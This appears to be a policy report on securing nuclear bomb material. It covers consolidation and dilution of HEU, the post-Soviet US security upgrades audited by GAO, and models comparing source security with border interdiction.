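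Governments can reduce the number of places they have to guard by shipping material back to the country that supplied it or by consolidation, which means moving scattered stocks into a few strong vaults. If ten buildings each have a 1 per cent chance of a theft every year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is nearly 10 per cent. Moving everything into two equally secure buildings reduces that to about 2 per cent, and the money for ten sets of guards can pay for much better security at two.

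Consolidation also means that thieves who break into a larger store may find more material, but this risk is usually outweighed by the benefit of removing a target entirely with each building closed. A store of 100 kg already holds enough for several bombs by the IAEA's planning figure, so enlarging it makes a theft only somewhat worse.

Dilution makes HEU useless to a terrorist group. Workers mix it with uranium that contains little uranium-235 until the enrichment falls well below 20 per cent. Mixing 25 kg of 90 per cent HEU with about 560 kg of natural uranium gives nearly 600 kg at 4.5 per cent, which can fuel power reactors. Making it usable in a bomb again would take an enrichment plant. Plutonium is harder to protect this way because a chemist can separate it from whatever it is mixed with. Bunn said the American method of diluting plutonium makes recovery only "reasonably difficult".

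A research reactor that runs on HEU will need new deliveries after its existing stock is removed, unless it is converted to low-enriched uranium or closed. Conversion means redesigning the fuel. Some reactors need a new type of fuel before they can convert, and closure may be better for those that are little used. In 2009 Bunn counted about 130 research reactors that still used HEU. *Securing the Bomb 2010* (Bunn 2010) reports that by 2010 the United States had helped to remove all the HEU from more than 47 facilities around the world.

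Conversion is especially useful because security rules for used reactor fuel can be too lenient. In 2009, American civilian rules waived the most expensive precautions for material that gave a radiation dose of one sievert per hour at one metre, because regulators assumed the radiation would keep thieves away. Bunn pointed to laboratory studies finding that thieves could carry such material to a waiting lorry with their bare hands without feeling sick.

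Removing material cannot replace guarding it everywhere, because countries with nuclear weapons intend to keep large stocks and some reactor operators will resist conversion. Strict security rules can persuade an owner to give up material. When the US Department of Energy raised its requirements after September 2001, the cost of meeting them gave its managers a reason to get rid of unneeded HEU and plutonium.

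### Protecting authorised shipments

Moving material to a safer place means taking it out of its vault. As Bunn points out, a vehicle cannot have thick walls that take many minutes to break through, which leaves the load exposed to armed theft. On the road, as at a site, responders must arrive before the thieves finish. If attackers can open a lorry and transfer its cargo in six minutes, police who arrive in 20 are too late. Guards therefore have to travel with the load and be strong enough to defeat the attackers or hold out until help comes.

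Planners can delay thieves with a reinforced vehicle and a container that is hard to open or lift. They can also vary the route and keep it secret, although an insider may reveal it. Early American practice was much weaker. A picture from a 1974 audit, included in Bunn's 2018 lecture, shows 82 kg of HEU travelling in an open truck.

Control and accounting begin before the vehicle leaves. Under the American rules, two people must watch the packing, weigh and measure each container and check its seal. The receiving site can then repeat the measurements and report any difference. According to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a site for customs regulations, companies that send several small shipments must either keep the total on the road below the threshold for the strictest security or give enough of the shipments full protection. Otherwise a company could avoid the strictest rules by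 dividing a large load into small ones.

The United States has pressed other countries to ship HEU and plutonium in forms that need chemical processing before anyone could use them in a bomb. This would give the police more time to find a stolen load, though it would not stop an armed gang from taking it.

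## What the post-Soviet security upgrades achieved

The largest test of securing nuclear material at its source began after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Over the next two decades the United States paid for fences, vaults and inventories at Russian nuclear sites, bought Russian weapons uranium for use as reactor fuel, and flew highly enriched uranium (HEU) out of Kazakhstan. GAO's reports from 1996 to 2020 give the fullest public account of the work inside Russia.

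### Conditions after 1991

The Soviet Union had produced up to 1,200 tonnes of HEU and 200 tonnes of plutonium, and protected them mainly by controlling people. Its weapons plants were in secret, fenced cities, where the KGB watched the staff and anyone who broke the rules faced severe punishment. In 1996 GAO reported that this system had decayed as the Soviet state collapsed. Inflation and late wages had impoverished nuclear workers, and the closed cities had opened to visiting businesspeople. An official at one major weapons site told the auditors that thieves had stolen platinum and gold there, but no nuclear material. Workers had also gained freedom of movement just as they lost their job security, a combination that the Stimson Center, an American research institute, describes as a temptation to sell material or knowledge.

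The accounts were poor because Soviet managers had used them to monitor production, not to detect theft. Some managers may have kept uranium off the books to cover a later shortfall. At an institute in Obninsk, staff were still counting 70,000 to 80,000 small disks of uranium and plutonium when GAO's auditors visited in 1995. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the auditors showed no identification when they entered a site that held several hundred kilograms of bomb material, though their host had cleared the visit in advance. The site had no fence of its own, and the auditors saw one unarmed guard.

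Thieves exploited these gaps. Leonid Smirnov, the Luch employee described above, stole the 1.5 kg of HEU in 20 to 25 small amounts during 1992. In March 1994 three men tried to sell about 3 kg of HEU in St Petersburg. According to Russian press reports, someone had carried it out of a plant near Moscow in an oversized glove. That August German officials seized 560 g of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide off a flight from Moscow, and in December police in Prague seized 2.7 kg of weapon-grade uranium. GAO observed that the authorities had detected such smuggling by chance, not through site controls or customs checks.

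### How Defense and Energy divided the work

Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme in 1991 and assigned it to the Department of Defense. The programme dealt mainly with weapons. It helped remove nuclear warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, helped Russia and Ukraine eliminate nuclear delivery systems, and improved the security of Russian warheads in storage and on trains.

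At first, the Department of Defense funded the work to secure nuclear material outside weapons, and the Department of Energy carried it out. Their agreements with the new governments favoured American suppliers and gave American officials the right to audit the spending. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to bomb material until January 1995, so until then the programme could work in Russia only on a production line for low-enriched fuel. By the end of fiscal year 1995, the programme had committed $59 million across four countries but spent less than $4 million.

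In April 1994 the Department of Energy began a less formal "lab-to-lab" programme, in which its laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian laboratories and could buy Russian equipment. The programme spent $14 million in its first two years. At a Kurchatov reactor site with about 80 kg of bomb material, it installed a new fence, cameras, a radiation monitor at the exit and a computerised inventory. Defense officials objected that the two programmes were complementary, and the auditors agreed. The contrast between the programmes was also smaller than the spending figures suggest, because GAO had found that the work done in Defense's programme was worth almost double its recorded spending.

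The Department of Energy took over both material programmes in fiscal year 1996. The Department of Defense kept its work on warheads, but in 1998 Energy also began protecting some of the Russian navy's warheads, at Russia's request. In 2003 GAO criticised the two departments for following inconsistent policies, and the departments later agreed on common designs. By late 2006, according to GAO, Energy had spent $374 million on 50 warhead sites, most of them temporary ones such as rail transfer points. Defense had spent $546 million on 12 sites and on warhead transport. According to *Nuclear security in Russia* (Bunn and Kovchegin, 2017), the departments eventually improved 97 warhead storage areas.

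### Project Sapphire

The United States removed an entire stock of weapon-grade HEU from Kazakhstan. After the Soviet collapse, Kazakh officials discovered about 600 kg of it at the Ulba metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in the east of the country, and told the United States. The HEU was left over from a cancelled naval reactor programme and, by one American official's estimate, was enough for more than two dozen weapons.

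An American engineer visited the plant in early 1994 and took samples, which confirmed that the uranium was about 90 per cent enriched. That October about 30 American specialists arrived in secret and spent about six weeks measuring the material and repacking it into containers suitable for air transport. In November US Air Force transport planes flew it to Delaware, and lorries took it to the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. Kazakhstan received money and aid in return.

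The uranium still needed guarding in Tennessee, but American officials could inspect the security there themselves. By 1996 GAO described Ulba as a low-priority site that made low-enriched fuel. The project succeeded partly because Kazakhstan wanted to give up the material. Russia regarded most of its own HEU as a national asset, so a similar airlift there was impossible.

### Russian weapons uranium as reactor fuel

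In February 1993, however, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of its surplus HEU from dismantled weapons, and the United States agreed to buy the diluted uranium for its power stations. At 90 per cent enrichment, 500 tonnes of HEU contains 450 tonnes of uranium-235, enough for 18,000 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure.

Russian plants converted the metal into a gas and mixed it with uranium enriched to about 1.5 per cent. If the product has an enrichment of 4.5 per cent, each tonne of HEU yields

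(90 − 1.5) / (4.5 − 1.5) = 29.5 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium

The full 500 tonnes would make nearly 15,000 tonnes of material for fuel. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. For much of the time before then, this fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Power companies paid for it, so the deal cost taxpayers little.

Without the agreement, Russia might now have about 1,180 tonnes of HEU instead of 680, and the reduction is hard to reverse. But the 500 tonnes removed were not necessarily the part of the stock most vulnerable to theft. Much of that uranium came from warheads, which American officials thought Russia guarded better than loose material.

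Dilution also created risks, because HEU had to be taken out of storage, transported and turned into forms that are harder to count. Over 20 years the plants processed an average of 25 tonnes a year. Even if they had measured that flow to within 0.1 per cent, the uncertainty would have been 25 kg a year, about enough for one bomb. Bunn and Kovchegin consider bulk processing the activity with the greatest risk of covert theft by insiders. The plants therefore needed good security during the work for the agreement to reduce the overall danger.

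### Quick fixes first

At the sites that kept their material, the Department of Energy worked in two stages. "Rapid upgrades" took six to twelve months. Workers bricked up windows and fitted stronger doors, locks and seals, and managers introduced the two-person rule. "Comprehensive upgrades" usually took another 18 to 24 months and added electronic sensors, cameras, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory.

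Making the quick fixes first gave many buildings some protection early. The department also accepted lower standards than it used at home to cover more material with its budget. According to GAO's 2001 report, the department gave priority to stopping single employees or small groups of criminals over terrorists with explosives. But most of the measures against insiders came in the second stage, according to GAO's 2007 report, so a building with only the quick fixes could still be weak against the thieves American officials considered the greatest threat.

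Three of the GAO reports give progress figures for the Russian buildings that held bomb material.

| GAO report | Buildings on the department's list | With at least quick fixes | With full systems | Material covered (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 252 | 115 | 81 | 192 |
| 2007 | 195 | 160 | 109 | about 300 |
| 2010 | 214 | 195 | not stated | not stated |

In 2001 the US Department of Energy considered 603 tonnes of Russian highly enriched uranium and plutonium to be at risk of theft. Full security systems protected 14 per cent of it, and quick fixes protected another 18 per cent. Progress was fastest at the less secret sites. The department had completed its work in 51 of 89 civilian buildings, but in only nine of 127 at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

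The auditors concluded that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft. They relied partly on a panel of American specialists, which had reviewed projects at 30 of the 40 sites and found that the systems reduced the risk at 22. The panel worked mostly from documents and interviews and seldom went to Russia. The auditors visited nine sites themselves. They saw strengthened vaults with working alarms, but at one site they found the gate to a building with nuclear material open and unguarded.

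### The buildings reported as "secured"

By the end of September 2006 the Department of Energy had spent about $1.3 billion on material security in Russia and other countries. About $685 million went on upgrades at Russian sites and $132 million on sites elsewhere. Another $494 million paid for related measures in Russia, such as secure lorries, guard equipment, and moving material into fewer buildings.

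The department said it had "secured" 175 of the 210 buildings in its plan, including 15 outside Russia. In its 2007 report, GAO called this count potentially misleading because the department treated a building as secure once it had the quick fixes. Work was unfinished at 51 of the 175 buildings. All 51 were in Russia's nuclear weapons complex, where they made up more than half of the 92 buildings counted as secure.

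The choice of unit also affected how complete the programme looked. In February 2006 the department switched from measuring the share of material protected to counting buildings. By that count the programme was 83 per cent finished, but only 59 per cent of the buildings had everything the department planned to install. The "secured" buildings held about 300 of the 600 tonnes of material it had set out to protect.

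A count of buildings is a poor measure of risk, since a small laboratory and a warehouse with tonnes of plutonium can each count as one building. It is a reasonable guide to how much installation work remains, and at some weapons sites the department counted separate storage areas within a large building for that reason. GAO recommended that the department's figures show how far the upgrades had progressed in each building, and the department generally agreed.

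### Weapons sites that stayed closed

Even the better figures left out places where Russia refused American help. In 2001 the department could not work in 104 buildings that together held hundreds of tonnes of material. Negotiators later gained access to some sensitive sites by offering alternatives such as remote video monitoring, but two sites where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads stayed closed. In November 2004 the United States let senior Russian officials into some of its own most sensitive sites, including the Pantex warhead plant in Texas. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear agency, did not grant similar access in return and also rejected American offers to help without visiting.

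In 2010 GAO listed three closed cities that Russia had excluded from the upgrades: Lesnoy, Trekhgorny and Zarechny. The 195 upgraded buildings were 91 per cent of the agreed list, which did not include these cities. They may have been better guarded than the civilian institutes, since secret weapons plants already had fences and troops. American officials could not check this, so the upgrade figures cannot show how safe Russia's stock was as a whole.

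The United States also made slow progress in persuading Russia to keep its material in fewer places. The Department of Energy had hoped to help empty 50 buildings and five whole sites by 2010, but it managed only 25 buildings and one site. Rosatom had not shared any plan for shrinking its complex, and the Russian government reportedly rejected an agreement that would have expanded the work. But American money helped close Russia's last three plutonium production reactors by paying to replace the heat and power they supplied. Together they had made about 1.2 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 150 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. The last one closed in April 2010.

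### Keeping the equipment working

Installed security equipment can deteriorate within a few years without maintenance. The Department of Energy completed its upgrades at one Russian site in 1998, then lost access from 1999 to 2002. When its staff returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair, and repairs cost about $800,000.

Congress wanted Russia to pay for the systems itself from 2013. But GAO's auditors visited four civilian institutes for the 2007 report, and officials at three doubted they could afford the upkeep. Some American equipment also lacked the Russian certification needed to use it legally, so the Russian government might refuse to maintain it.

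The department therefore began to support training, written procedures, spare parts and Russian regulations. In fiscal year 2009 it spent about $100 million on this support for Russian material and warhead sites. It also rated each site on seven measures of how well it could run its own security. GAO reported that between its 2010 review and the last ratings, most of them from 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half. Many sites still scored low in some areas.

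### The end of cooperation in 2014

Russia had grown tired of receiving aid. It told a summit in 2010 that it had no vulnerable nuclear material, and its officials wanted the United States to treat them as equal partners. The Cooperative Threat Reduction agreement with Russia expired in June 2013, but some of the work continued under a narrower legal arrangement.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 ended most of the remaining security cooperation. According to the Stanley Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Security Policy* (2015), the United States imposed sanctions and suspended several official contacts, including a joint working group on nuclear energy and security. That December, Russia stopped nearly all the joint work. Bunn and Kovchegin attribute the decision to the political conflict, Russian unease about Americans visiting secret sites, and resentment at being cast as a weak state in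 need of help. Congress has since largely barred the Department of Energy from paying for new work in Russia.

The department had expected to continue its support until 2018, so the break left projects unfinished. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, towers and sensors. At another, Russia never signed contracts to move the guards closer to the material ($1 million) and to update alarm software ($300,000). American staff estimated that one site had completed 90 per cent of its projects and others less. The department's records were too patchy for GAO to calculate a total.

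Insiders could exploit some gaps. Bunn and Kovchegin report that at some sites an employee could open a security grating over a window from inside without setting off an alarm. Russian rules required two people to enter a sensitive area together, but did not require them to stay within sight of each other.

In 2020 GAO reported that Russian sites had probably kept up their protection against outsiders but probably lacked adequate protection against insiders. Experts told the auditors that Russian managers preferred to spend money on guards and fences. One expert said the security services had tightened control of the closed cities, which may have reduced the insider threat for a time but could make managers complacent about inventories.

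This finding is an informed opinion based on interviews with six experts outside government, not on an inspection. Russia refused the auditors' requests for meetings, the CIA did not provide the threat information they asked for, and the views of American officials and laboratory staff on current risks remained classified. Most of the department's direct observations dated from 2014 or earlier.

Other evidence from the first years after the break is mixed. Rosatom reported improving the physical protection of 49 buildings and 28 km of fencing in 2016. Bunn and Kovchegin estimated from published contracts that Rosatom's sites bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of security goods and services a year. Russia could clearly afford good security, but Rosatom's targets for site managers weighted profit more heavily than security, and small research institutes had little income to spend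 on it.

### Evidence from 2022 to 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made outside checks even harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, ranks the 22 countries with bomb material by nuclear security conditions. NTI (2023) placed Russia 18th, with 53 points out of 100, three fewer than in 2020. The decline came from greater political instability, less effective government and weaker international commitments. Russia's score for security and control measures stayed at 70.

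Within that category, Russia received 90 for control and accounting, 64 for preventing insider threats, 60 for physical protection and 50 for security culture. These scores do not confirm the experts' view in 2020 that protection against insiders was the weaker side. However, the index mainly assesses published laws and regulations, which can remain in force after a site stops following them, while the experts judged how managers behave.

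Later sources give little information about individual Russian sites, and those cited here do not show whether the alarms and inventories at any particular site still work. NTI's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025) finds that progress on insider threats and security culture has stagnated across countries with nuclear facilities, but it does not single out Russia. The Moscow Times' *The System Built to Manage Russia's Nuclear Legacy Is Crumbling* (2025) reports that the war ended nearly all foreign cooperation on cleaning up old nuclear sites. That work mostly concerned waste, but it had given foreigners another way to observe the Russian nuclear industry. TASS's *Putin calls safety at nuclear facilities absolute priority for Russia* (2025) reports that President Vladimir Putin called the physical protection of nuclear facilities an "absolute priority" in September 2025.

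### Did the upgrades prevent thefts?

If large thefts became rare in the mid-1990s, the security upgrades can explain only a small part of the change. Most of the known thefts and seizures involving kilograms of HEU date from the first half of the 1990s, and later cases usually involved much less, such as the roughly 100 g that Georgia seized in 2006. But by early 1996 Defense's programme had not finished a single material security project, and in 2001 full systems still covered only 14 per cent of the material at risk.

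Russia's economic recovery is the main alternative explanation. Employees who receive a decent wage on time have less reason to steal, and a richer state can pay its guards. But the recovery began only after the financial crisis of 1998, so it cannot explain an early decline either. Other possible causes include arrests that frightened off amateurs, the discovery that uranium was hard to sell, and tighter control by the security services. Bunn and Kovchegin credit cooperation with the United States and other countries, Russia's own efforts, and the economic recovery, but don't specify how much each contributed.

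There may be no meaningful way to divide the credit for fewer thefts between better security and better wages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten employees a year try to steal HEU and half succeed, for five thefts. Better wages alone might cut the attempts to four and the thefts to two. Better security alone might cut the success rate to 10 per cent and the thefts to one. Together they would cut thefts to 0.4 a year. Each prevents fewer additional thefts once the other is in place. Better security would still help if wages collapsed again, provided the site maintained it.

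Comparing upgraded buildings with those that Russia kept closed might help separate the causes. If both groups had equally few thefts, the upgrades would look less important. But nobody can count undetected thefts from either group, and the closed sites probably had stronger guards to begin with.

Radiation monitors and better inventories should have made it easier for sites to discover thefts, so the number of known cases might have risen if thefts had continued at the same rate. The lack of such a rise is only modest evidence that the upgrades reduced theft, because Russia could keep discoveries secret and police effort also changed.

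A better argument for the programmes than theft counts is that American teams saw specific weaknesses and removed them. Kurchatov's reactor site gained a fence, alarms and an exit monitor. At Obninsk, where staff had not known how many disks they had, the programme paid for bar codes, seals, measurements and a computerised inventory. Luch, where Smirnov's repeated thefts had gone unnoticed, became a model site, although Bunn and Kovchegin give much of the credit to its managers. A thief using the methods of 1992 would have faced more obstacles at each site.

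The argument shows that theft became harder, but not how many people would have attempted it. It is also weaker for improvements that depend on daily effort, because a Russian manager can stop testing an alarm or let two employees work out of each other's sight, and foreigners may never find out. Project Sapphire and the fuel agreement do not have this weakness, because the HEU is no longer there to guard.

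## Comparing the value of source security and interdiction

The post-Soviet upgrades made theft harder at many sites, and police have sometimes caught thieves who got past the guards. A government that funds both source security and interdiction has to decide where to spend the next dollar. Bunn and Levi both rank source security first. They disagree about how much the later layers of defence add, largely because they assume different kinds of terrorists.

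### Bunn's argument

Bunn starts with the number of places to defend. He compares border detection to a football team defending a goal line thousands of kilometres long, much of it wilderness. Millions of people and vehicles cross legally every year, and when he wrote, anyone could sail an ocean-going yacht up the Hudson without inspection. By contrast, only about 85 facilities still operate with highly enriched uranium (HEU).

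His next premise is that stolen material is hard to recognise even when it passes a detector. Because of the physics of HEU, a small, shielded package may not set off an alarm.

The last premise is that nuclear material is easier to locate before it is stolen. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, calls "certainty of location" the great advantage of guarding material at its source. A guard knows which room to watch, but after a theft the police do not know where the material is and may not know that any is missing. Better detectors would only partly solve this problem, because someone still has to bring the detector close to the right vehicle.

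Interdiction is difficult because smugglers have many possible routes and the weak radiation from HEU is hard to detect at a distance. If there were only ten routes, officers could open every load, and the weak radiation would hardly matter. The number of routes would matter much less if aircraft could detect HEU from a kilometre up. Because neither condition holds, Bunn concludes that source security has the most leverage.

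The premises are well supported, but they describe how well each layer can work, not what it would cost to improve. Having few sites also does not make them easy to secure. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of Levi's 2007 book *On Nuclear Terrorism*, summarises Levi's doubts about guarding uranium like the gold in Fort Knox. The gold hardly ever moves and its owners know how much they have, whereas nuclear sites ship and process their material, and some countries have never carried out a full physical inventory.

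Security at the source could still improve a lot. In *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it*, Bunn (2020) counts about 20 seizures of stolen HEU or plutonium in 25 years, during which some 300 facilities held such material. That is about one seizure for every 375 years of operation at a facility. By comparison, the American safety goal for reactors is no more than one case of major core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Several seizures may have come from the same theft, and many of the thefts date from Russia in the 1990s, so the current rate of theft is probably lower, though any undetected thefts would raise it.

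### Levi's argument

Levi told the Senate in 2006 that source security would always be the most powerful defence but would "never be sufficient alone". He reasoned that terrorists have to succeed at every step of a plot, so defenders need to stop them only once.

Levi argues against rejecting a defence just because a clever group could evade it. He would consider any measure that makes plots harder and more likely to fail, as long as it is part of a broader system. Such measures include border controls, police work, intelligence, and efforts to disrupt terrorists' recruitment and finances. Many of them also work against ordinary terrorism, so preventing nuclear plots need not justify their whole cost.

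In his book, Levi calls the underlying idea "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism," meaning that whatever can go wrong for the plotters might well go wrong. Their uranium might be impure or catch fire while they shape it, or their supplier might be a police officer. Potter finds the general argument convincing but complains that Levi never specifies which imperfect plots governments should prepare for, and he adds that things can go wrong for governments too.

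### Multiplying the layers

Suppose that layer *i* stops a fraction *q*ᵢ of the plots that reach it. If the layers work independently, a plot's chance of getting through all *n* of them is

*P* = (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ)

In Levi's example, twenty measures each stop 10 per cent of plots. A plot's chance of getting past all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so together they stop about 88 per cent, which Levi rounds to 90.

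Independence means that a plot's chance of getting past one layer is the same whether or not it got past the others. That is unlikely if some groups are more capable than others. In the extreme case, a group with the skill to defeat one layer can defeat them all. The first layer then stops the 10 per cent of groups that lack the skill, and the other nineteen stop none of the remaining 90 per cent.

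A less extreme and more realistic mixture might be half careless groups and half experts. If each layer stops 20 per cent of the careless groups that reach it and none of the experts, it would still stop 10 per cent of an even mix. Twenty layers would together stop nearly 99 per cent of the careless groups, or about 49 per cent of all groups.

Bunn's 2020 lecture gives reasons to expect this kind of dependence. Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, will try to find the least protected site and make the main system and its backup fail together. Corruption can also cause both to fail, since an official who controls the guards and the local police could help a thief past both.

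Machines can also fail together. Merrick and McLay (2010), in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, calculated that if a container set off an alarm in all five of five scans by ordinary portal monitors, the cause would still almost certainly be harmless radioactive goods, because a load of ceramic tiles that sets off one monitor will probably set off the rest. If each monitor reacted to such goods only 1 per cent of the time, instead of the 80 per cent Merrick and McLay assumed, five alarms would mean a 98 per cent chance of a real threat.

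It is therefore better to add a layer that works differently from the existing ones. Some pairs of layers perform better than the formula predicts. For example, lead that hides uranium from a radiation monitor makes the uranium easier to detect with an X-ray scanner.

### What ten more points are worth

With two layers, the formula is *P* = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*), where *s* is the share of plots stopped at the source and *b* is the share of the rest stopped at the border. The figures below are invented.

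| | Stopped at the source | Stopped at the border | Plots that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ten points more at the source | 90% | 20% | 8% |
| Ten points more at the border | 80% | 30% | 14% |

The improvement at the source prevents four times as many successful plots as the improvement at the border. The source improvement halves thefts, from 20 per hundred plots to 10, while the border improvement reduces the share of smugglers who get through from 80 per cent to 70.

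This result depends on the starting figures, because under the formula an extra point is worth more when added to the stronger layer. If the border stopped 80 per cent and the source 20 per cent, ten more points at the border would be worth four times as much as ten more at the source. The case for prioritising the source therefore depends on Bunn's premises, which explain why guards can reach 80 or 90 per cent and border officers probably cannot.

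Cost can reverse the ranking. In the example, a percentage point at the border is better value if it costs less than a quarter as much as one at the source. Suppose ten points cost $1 billion at the source and $200 million at the border. Spending $1 billion at the source would reduce successful plots to 8 per cent. The same money would buy 50 points at the border, raising the share of plots stopped there to 70 per cent and reducing successful plots to 6 per cent.

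Border protection would probably not stay that cheap all the way to 70 per cent, because governments can make the easiest improvements first. The same is true at nuclear sites. Bunn notes that simple upgrades are enough against one insider or a handful of lightly armed outsiders, but stopping large, well-armed teams and groups of insiders is expensive. Bricking up the windows of a poorly guarded institute may be an excellent investment even if adding another platoon at a fortified weapons plant would be a poor one.

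### The weakest route and the weakest site

An average catch rate means little when smugglers can choose their route. Imagine that officers catch 50 per cent of smugglers at a container port, 30 per cent at a road crossing and 5 per cent on a mountain path. A smuggler who knows these odds and can use any of the three will take the path. If the government raises the port's rate to 90 per cent, that smuggler still faces a 5 per cent chance of being caught.

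Against a smuggler who picks a route at random, the same improvement raises the catch rate from 28 to 42 per cent. Real smugglers probably fall somewhere in between, because protection depends on the weakest route they can both identify and use. They may not know how good the detectors are, and the mountain path may require a guide who could betray them.

Thieves can choose among sites in the same way, so Bunn expects the least secure ones to account for most of the risk. No binding global rules set a minimum, so security tends to stay close to what each country requires. Upgrading a few sites in the countries with the weakest requirements could therefore reduce the risk far more than spreading the money evenly across all sites.

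Source security upgrades may hardly matter if one poorly guarded site remains in a country that refuses help, because a group that can reach that site has no reason to attack a better-guarded one. But the number of sites is finite, and each has an owner who can improve its security or remove the material. Smuggling routes are harder to eliminate, since closing one mountain path may leave another open in the next valley.

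Distance and local support also limit the thieves' choice of site. Bunn points out that a site in Pakistan needs stronger protection than a comparable one in Canada, because terrorists can operate more easily there. Thieves may also respond to better guards by recruiting more people or buying better weapons.

### Bunn's model of a whole plot

Bunn's 2006 model divides a plot into acquiring the material, making a working bomb, and delivering and detonating it. He calls his inputs "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to substitute their own. He assumes that two capable groups exist and that each has a 30 per cent chance of trying to acquire material in any year.

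| How the group tries to get material | Chance of choosing this way | Chance of success | Chance of success after site upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| From a state | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| All four combined | 100% | 20% | 11% |

A group with material has a 40 per cent chance of making a working bomb and then a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt therefore has a 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 5.6 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. With 0.6 attempts a year on average, the risk is about 3.4 per cent a year and 29 per cent over ten years.

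Bunn then supposes that better site security halves the chance that a theft succeeds and makes the black market less productive, though it cannot remove material already stolen. He also assumes that the lower odds of success deter a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk falls to 14 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent without that deterrence.

On the same inputs, to match this through interdiction, police and border officers would have to stop about 55 per cent of the plots that now get past them, if the number of attempts and the success rate of thefts stayed the same. If better interdiction also discouraged a fifth of the attempts, they would have to stop about 45 per cent. Both figures are demanding, but they depend on Bunn's assumption that upgrades can halve the success rate of thefts worldwide.

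Bunn also tests a counterterrorism policy that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the others 40 per cent less likely to succeed. He reports that the ten-year risk falls to 9.4 per cent, which would make this policy better than the site upgrades. But he applies the 40 per cent cut to the yearly risk of 3.4 per cent instead of the 5.6 per cent chance of success per attempt. The corrected ten-year risk is about 15 per cent, close to the result for the upgrades.

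The overall risk is much less certain than these comparisons suggest. In 2020 Bunn ran the model with pessimistic and then optimistic inputs and got ten-year risks of 27 per cent and 0.78 per cent, a 35-fold difference. He considers even the lower figure far too high for an event that could devastate a city. Because the model multiplies the probabilities of each step, halving the chance of success for every way of acquiring material roughly halves the risk with either set of inputs. The uncertainty therefore affects how much governments should spend in total more than how they should divide the money.

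### Models of container screening

*Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers* (Wein, Wilkins and colleagues, 2006) models border screening in more detail, as a game. The government chooses its inspection plan first. The smugglers then choose the shielding, container size and type of shipper that give them the best chance of getting past it.

Wein and colleagues' model has eleven layers, from seals and document checks to radiation monitors, imaging machines and manual searches at two ports. Under the American policy of the time, officers tested only the containers that customs software had flagged. The smugglers' best choice was a heavily shielded weapon in a short container from an ordinary shipper. Only the seal and the software could then lead to detection, and Wein and colleagues assumed a 5 per cent chance for each, so the overall chance was 1 − 0.95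 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent. They admit that they chose the two 5 per cent figures somewhat arbitrarily, but they tried to err on the high side.

Raising the chance of detection to at least 90 per cent would cost an estimated $2 billion a year at American ports or $11 billion at foreign ones. Most of the money would pay for staff, especially teams to open containers that the imaging machines could not penetrate. More powerful X-ray machines would roughly halve the cost. Even then, a single year of testing at American ports could have cost about as much as the $1.3 billion that the Department of Energy had spent on material security in Russia and other countries up to September 2006. Smugglers in the model also cannot switch from containers to a hired boat, so the 90 per cent applies only to smuggling by container.

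Merrick and McLay asked whether screening containers was worthwhile. They modelled a dirty bomb that would cause $40 billion in damage, far less than a nuclear explosion would. They assumed that 204 million containers would arrive over ten years, with a 10 per cent chance that someone would try to smuggle radiological material in one of them. They also assumed that half the shipments that got through would lead to an attack. On these assumptions, the expected loss is only $10 per container.

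In the model, scanning a container costs $6 and inspecting it costs $600. An alarm raises the expected loss to about $320, so the cheapest response is to ignore it, and under these assumptions the money spent on scanning is wasted.

The answer changes if scanning deters smugglers. Merrick and McLay found that scanning pays for itself if attempts would be at least 60 per cent more common without it. But in their model officers still ignore the alarms, so scanning would deter smugglers only until they found this out. Merrick and McLay also acknowledge that smugglers might switch to another route, in which case a 60 per cent difference in attempts by container could mean a much smaller difference in attacks.

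Bakir and von Winterfeldt (2011), in *Is Better Nuclear Weapon Detection Capability Justified?*, included nuclear bombs and reached a more favourable result. They assumed a 20 per cent chance of an attempt in ten years, with a quarter of attempts involving a nuclear weapon. They also assumed that a nuclear attack would kill 150,000 people and cost $2 trillion. They compared five plans for American portal monitors. The worst was to stop installing new ones, which had an expected cost of $24.2 billion over ten years, including the cost of attacks. The best had an expected cost of $19.3 billion and used the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal only for second inspections. The government later cancelled that portal.

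Part of that advantage comes from assuming that the best plan would deter 15 per cent of attempts. Without that assumption, the plan still comes out ahead on their other inputs, but by about $2 billion instead of $5 billion. The best choice was to buy more of the old portals when they assumed that the new ones were no better at detecting HEU, which is consistent with testimony from the head of the programme.

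These two studies differ largely because they consider different types of attack. A radiation monitor that is too expensive as a defence against dirty bombs can be worth buying if it has even a modest chance of stopping a nuclear weapon. Neither study examines whether the same money would prevent more attacks if spent on security at a foreign nuclear site. Bunn's model can compare the effects of site security and interdiction, but it does not include the cost of either.

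### Less capable groups and the fear of failure

Levi thinks planners pay too much attention to the "ten-foot tall" terrorist, who is resourceful and lucky enough to evade any defence. He wants them to prepare for "five-foot tall" terrorists too, who are dangerous but limited. Such a group may have to take whatever material it can find, which could be plutonium or HEU made from used reactor fuel. Both are easier to detect than the purest uranium.

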